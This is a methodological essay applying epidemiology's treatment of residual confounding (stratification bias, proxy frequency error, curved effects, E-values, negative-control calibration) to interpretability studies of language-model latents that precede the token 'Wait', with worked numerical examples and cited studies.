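A sham intervention can't test the claim that a latent is more active before "Wait" than elsewhere, because that claim is about text nobody has disturbed. It depends on matching or statistical adjustment, and both usually leave some confounding behind. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding, and it has four main sources:

| Source | Example in a study of "Wait" |
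|---|---|
| Coarse categories | The "common" tokens include "the" and words a hundred times rarer |
| A badly measured confounder | Token counts come from web text, but the model also trained on written-out reasoning |
| The wrong functional form | The regression fits a straight line to a U-shaped effect of frequency |
| A confounder nobody listed | The model often changes topic just before "Wait" |

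Finer categories, better counts and more flexible curves help only with the confounders a researcher has listed.

### How much a median split removes

In 1968, the statistician William Cochran calculated how much bias remains when researchers group people by a confounder and compare only people in the same group. One of his examples, which Rubin and Rosenbaum (2012) cite in *Reducing Bias in Observational Studies Using Subclassification on the Propensity Score*, compared the death rates of cigarette smokers, cigar and pipe smokers, and non-smokers within age groups. Some bias remains because one kind of smoker can still be older than another within an age group.

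| Groups of equal size | Bias removed | Left of a false difference of 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.04 |

These figures assume that the confounder is normally distributed and has a linear effect, and that its spread is the same in cases and controls and its averages differ only slightly.

Suppose that in a study of many doubt words, the words at emission positions average half a standard deviation higher in log frequency than the words at control positions. If a latent's activity rises by 2 for each standard deviation of log frequency, frequency alone creates a false difference of 1.00. Splitting the tokens at the median frequency and comparing within each half still leaves a false difference of 0.36.

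The 64% comes from how much of the variation a split captures. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* treats a split as an extreme form of measurement error and gives the correlation between the original variable and its two-category version:

correlation = h / √(pq),

where h is the height of the normal curve at the cut, and p and q are the shares on either side. At the median this is 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.80, and its square is 0.64. An uneven split does worse. Separating the most common 10% of tokens from the rest would remove only 34% of the bias.

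Token frequencies may also be far from normally distributed, even on a log scale. With a long-tailed exponential distribution, the same calculation gives 48% for a median split.

Collecting more text leaves this bias the same size but makes it more likely to be statistically significant. Suppose five bins leave a false difference of 0.10. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.28 and the difference isn't significant, but with 10,000 pairs the standard error falls to 0.028 and the same difference is highly significant. In *Determination of the optimal number of strata for bias reduction*, Akers (2010) simulated samples of 100 to 50,000 people with 3 to 20 groups and found that using more than the usual five groups removed more bias, especially in large samples.

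However, De Stavola and Cox (2008), in *On the consequences of overstratification*, show that dividing the data into too many small groups can reduce precision, while using too few risks bias. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* cites advice to repeat the analysis with different groupings, which shows whether the estimate still changes as the groups get smaller.

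The number of bins also grows quickly with the number of confounders. *Confounding adjustment performance of ordinal analysis methods in stroke studies* simulated five continuous confounders, which produced 1,024 possible bins. The estimate from these bins had a bias of 0.04, compared with 0.00 for regression, and was much more variable.

### Token counts from another corpus

Many companies keep their training data secret, so researchers count tokens in some other collection of text. These proxy counts contain errors. Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith (2017), in *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*, describe the quality of a measurement by the share of its variance that is real:

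reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

Suppose the base-10 logarithm of frequency has a standard deviation of 0.7 among both cases and controls, and the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.35, which is a factor of about 2.2 in frequency. The reliability is then 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.12) = 0.80. If the errors are random, even perfect matching on the proxy leaves 20% of the frequency effect. Matching in five bins leaves 28%, because it removes only 90% of the 80% that perfect matching would remove.

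Checking the balance of the matched groups won't reveal residual confounding by frequency, because the standardised mean difference on the frequency proxy could be zero while the true frequencies still differ.

Systematic errors in frequency estimates are worse than random ones. Doubt words are probably more common in written-out reasoning than on the web. If web counts understate the frequency of every doubt word by a factor of three, a doubt word and a control word that both occur 20 times per million on the web might occur 60 and 20 times per million in the training data. Matching on web counts would then create a frequency difference that might not have existed before matching.

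Researchers can estimate the size of these errors by comparing the proxy with the real counts in a public training set, such as Pythia's. If the proxy is wrong about doubt words in that set, it may well be wrong for other models too.

### A straight line through a curved effect

Regression avoids bins, but its equation needs roughly the right shape. In a constructed example, a latent's activity rises by 2 times the squared distance between a token's log frequency and the average, so the latent is more active for rare and common tokens than for those in between. Cases and controls have the same average log frequency, but the standard deviation is 0.5 among cases and 0.7 among controls. Frequency therefore adds an average of 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 to the latent's activity among cases and 2 × 0.49 = 0.98 among controls.

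This creates a false difference of −0.48. The standardised mean difference is zero, and linear adjustment removes none of the false difference. Comparing the two groups' spreads as well as their averages would reveal the problem.

*Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates* compares several ways to handle curved effects. Categories are easy to apply but assume the effect is the same throughout each category. Splines, which join short lines or curves end to end, usually follow the true effect more closely. If a spline and a straight line give clearly different estimates for the latent, the straight line probably has the wrong shape.

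### Matching latents on how often they fire

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, show how an estimate can change as matching gets stricter. They asked whether the latents that account for most of an autoencoder's activity are harder to interpret than the rest. For each latent, one language model wrote an explanation from examples, and a second used that explanation to rank sets of three new examples by how strongly they activated the latent. The latent's score was the share of sets ranked perfectly. Guessing would give a score of one in six.

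The dominant latents, the top quarter by average share of activity, also tended to fire more often, so firing frequency could explain a difference in scores. Zhang and Wang paired each dominant latent with the closest available latent from the other three quarters of the same autoencoder. They used a caliper, a limit on how far apart the two could rank by firing frequency. A caliper of 0.05 allows a gap of up to five percentile points.

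| Comparison | Pairs kept | Standardised mean difference | Gap in score, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | | 0.715 | −1.59 (−2.30 to −0.89) |
| Caliper 0.20 | 86% | 0.165 | −2.00 (−2.85 to −1.16) |
| Caliper 0.10 | 70% | 0.080 | −2.07 (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| Caliper 0.05 | 55% | 0.034 | −2.45 (−3.67 to −1.24) |

The gap grew as the imbalance in firing frequency shrank. If firing frequency had created the gap, the gap should have moved towards zero, so frequency doesn't explain it. Taken at face value, the result suggests that the imbalance had made the gap look smaller than it was.

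That second conclusion is less certain. The intervals overlap heavily, and the tightest caliper discards 45% of the dominant latents. Suppose the gap was −2.45 among the retained latents and about −0.5 among the discarded ones. The overall gap would then be about −1.6 even if frequency differences had not masked any of it. Comparing the retained latents with unmatched controls would help distinguish the two explanations.

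Zhang and Wang also point out that they matched only on firing frequency. Dominant latents may respond to different kinds of grammar, position or meaning, and no caliper on firing frequency can correct for that.

### Adjusting 62 million predictions

Regression can keep all the data. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) used it to compare a transformer with a hybrid model, which combines attention with recurrent layers that carry a running state through the text. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and a similar training recipe. For each token in a large collection of text, Li and Merrill subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's, so a positive gap means the hybrid predicted the token better.

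Both models predict the same token from the same preceding text, so differences between tokens can't explain the hybrid's average advantage. But they can explain why the advantage is larger for some kinds of word. It averaged 0.0384 nats for content words such as nouns and verbs and 0.0238 for function words such as "of" and "the", a difference of 0.0146. Content words are also rarer and harder to predict. Li and Merrill therefore fitted a regression of this form:

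gap = word class + type of text + position in the word + position in the sequence + difficulty + difficulty² + repetition + log distance to the previous occurrence + log frequency.

After adjustment, the difference between content and function words fell to about 0.0035, or 24% of its original size. In a second pair of models, from Nvidia, it fell from 0.0102 to 0.0015. The difference kept the same direction in both pairs.

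The adjusted figure could still be too large or too small. The regression models the effect of frequency as linear in log frequency, which may not remove all of it. It also measures difficulty by the models' own loss, which depends partly on how well their architectures work. Adjusting for that loss could therefore remove some of the real difference, as in the example of matching on the model's own probability.

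The sample of 62 million predictions makes the estimate precise, but it could still be biased. All the variables together explained only 0.2% of the variation between tokens. Most of the remaining variation may have nothing to do with word class, so the low figure doesn't invalidate the result. Li and Merrill say that their controls reduce confounding but don't eliminate it.

### How strong an unlisted confounder would have to be

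Researchers can't adjust for a confounder they haven't thought of, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be. VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value for this purpose in 2017. For an observed risk ratio R above 1,

E = R + √( R × (R − 1) ).

A confounder could explain the whole association if its risk ratios with the exposure and the outcome were both at least E, but not if both were below E. If the observed risk ratio is below 1, the researcher takes its inverse before calculating E.

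The full-stop latent from the first constructed example shows why a large E-value can be false comfort. The odds that it was active were 4.5 times as high before "Wait" as at random positions. Because "Wait" is rare among all positions, this is close to a risk ratio, and

E = 4.5 + √(4.5 × 3.5) = 8.5.

In medicine, a confounder that strong would be unusual. But in this example, full stops explained the entire association. Sentence ends were 7 times as common among positions where the latent was active as among the others, and "Wait" was about 36 times as likely at a sentence end as elsewhere. Two unequal links can produce a false risk ratio of up to

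(a × b) / (a + b − 1) = (7 × 36) / (7 + 36 − 1) = 6.0,

which is more than enough to account for 4.5. The link of 7 is weaker than 8.5, but the link of 36 makes up for it. Text contains many such strong links, because grammar makes some tokens nearly impossible in most places. A researcher should therefore compare an E-value with the strength of measured confounders such as punctuation.

Token probabilities also have to meet several conditions before the formula applies:

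- The input must be a ratio of probabilities. At sentence ends where "Wait" has a probability of 0.50 with the latent active and 0.30 without it, the risk ratio is 1.67 and the odds ratio is 2.33. Using the odds ratio by mistake would raise the E-value from 2.7 to 4.1.
- The researcher must average the probabilities over positions before taking the ratio. A difference in logits or in average activity has no direct E-value.
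- The exposure needs a clear definition, such as activity above a threshold chosen in advance.
- The worry must be confounding. The E-value doesn't cover positions selected using later text, or activations read one token too late.

Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the confidence limit closer to 1. If the risk ratio is 2.4 and its lower confidence limit is 1.5, the E-value is 4.2 for the estimate and 2.4 for the limit.

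### Calibrating against many negative controls

A negative control can show that bias exists, but Sanderson and colleagues explain why subtracting its result from the main one fails to correct the bias when the two have different measurement errors. Studies of smoking in pregnancy often use the father's smoking as a control for the mother's. In one simulation of this kind of study, neither exposure affected the outcome, but a shared confounder gave each a false association of 0.140, so subtracting one from the other correctly gave zero.

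When 10% of the control's values were wrong, its association fell to 0.093, and the subtraction produced a false effect of 0.046. The same could happen if the autoencoder captures a control latent's activity less accurately. Sanderson and colleagues recommend using the comparison as one piece of evidence about whether an effect exists, not to correct its size.

Researchers can instead use many negative controls to estimate the range of bias. Bots and colleagues describe this method, called empirical calibration, which Schuemie and colleagues developed. Each control must have no causal effect, but it doesn't need exactly the same bias as the main comparison. The researcher fits a normal distribution to the controls' estimates, allowing for the sampling error in each, then tests the main estimate against that distribution instead of against zero. The original examples used 37 and 67 controls.

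For "Wait", the controls could be dozens of latents that fire about as often as the one under study but don't affect the token. Suppose their log odds ratios average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.30 after allowing for sampling error. The latent under study has a log odds ratio of 1.00 and a standard error of 0.20. The usual test gives z = 1.00 / 0.20 = 5.0, which looks overwhelming. The calibrated test gives

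z = (1.00 − 0.40) / √(0.30² + 0.20²) = 1.7,

with a p-value of about 0.10. Many latents with no effect on "Wait" would show a similar association.

Interpretability researchers can check that the controls have no effect much more directly than epidemiologists can. They can ablate each candidate latent just before "Wait" and keep those whose ablation leaves the "Wait" logit unchanged. This check can miss an effect if another component compensates for the ablated latent.

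A normal distribution may fit the controls' log odds ratios poorly. Suppose 80% of the controls have no bias and the other 20% respond to full stops, which gives them a log odds ratio of 1.5. The fitted distribution has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.60. Another full-stop latent with a log odds ratio of 1.5 and little sampling error would then have a z of 2.0 and seem significant, although a fifth of the controls have the same log odds ratio. Plotting the controls would show the two clusters. The researcher could also choose only controls that fire at full stops as often as the latent under study.

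Calibrating a confidence interval also requires controls with known, nonzero effects. Epidemiologists can create these, for example by doubling how often a control outcome occurs in the data. In a language model, a researcher could add a fixed amount to a token's logit wherever a control latent is active, generate new text, and check whether the analysis recovers that amount.

### When to change the experiment

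If an estimate keeps changing as the researcher adds confounders or narrows the bins, it is usually better to change the experiment than to keep adjusting. For example, Zhang and Wang avoided confounding by context when they compared two latents in a small Pythia model, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". Comparing the latents' effects where they naturally fire would also have compared two kinds of sentence, so they used 18 short prompts, such as "The committee's primary", where neither latent was active at the last token. They added each latent's direction at that token with the same strength and measured the logit of "aim".

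The two directions raised it by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. Their average advantage over the directions of two latents that fired about as often but pointed elsewhere was 0.47 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.60). Context can't explain this difference, because every direction was added to the same prompts at the same position. However, the test covers only one pair of latents, and Zhang and Wang had found the target word by exploration before fixing the prompts. The test also measures the effect of adding the directions, not how much the latents contribute in ordinary text.

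Li and Merrill used fixed templates for a similar reason. One template introduces two people of different genders with different jobs, adds filler text, and then requires a pronoun. The score compares "he" and "she". Another opens a bracket or tag and later requires the matching close. The filler was 32 to 1,024 tokens long and came from the same distribution for both the hybrid and the transformer. The hybrid did better on the pronouns and the transformer did better on the closing tokens, even though both tasks depend on earlier text. These templates don't need a regression to separate frequency from word class, but they contain a narrow range of sentences.

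Matching control positions more closely adds little support to a claim that a latent affects whether the model emits "Wait", but a claim about the latent's activity in natural text still depends on that matching.

### Cases without a match

Strict matching also changes which cases a result describes. Suppose a researcher finds good controls for 600 of the 1,000 positions where a model emits "Wait". In these 600 cases, the latent's activity is on average 0.10 higher before "Wait" than at the controls. In the other 400, the average difference would be 0.50 if suitable controls existed. The matched estimate of 0.10 is correct for the 600 cases but understates the average over all 1,000, which is 0.26.

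Akers cites earlier work in which dropping unmatched cases left much more bias than accepting inexact matches. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* describes an education example in which researchers divided schools into seven groups and dropped one because it had no matches, so their result didn't apply to the schools in that group.

A paper should therefore report how many cases it dropped and how they differed from the rest, for example in position, punctuation and the probability of "Wait". The researcher can also use a wider caliper and adjust for the remaining differences within pairs. If the estimate hardly changes, the dropped cases probably matter less.

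Ablation doesn't need a matched control position, so the researcher can run it on all 1,000 cases. If removing the latent lowers the logit of "Wait" equally in the matched and unmatched cases, the effect found in the matched cases probably extends to the unmatched ones. If the drop is much larger in the unmatched cases, the matched sample left out the cases where the latent has the most effect.
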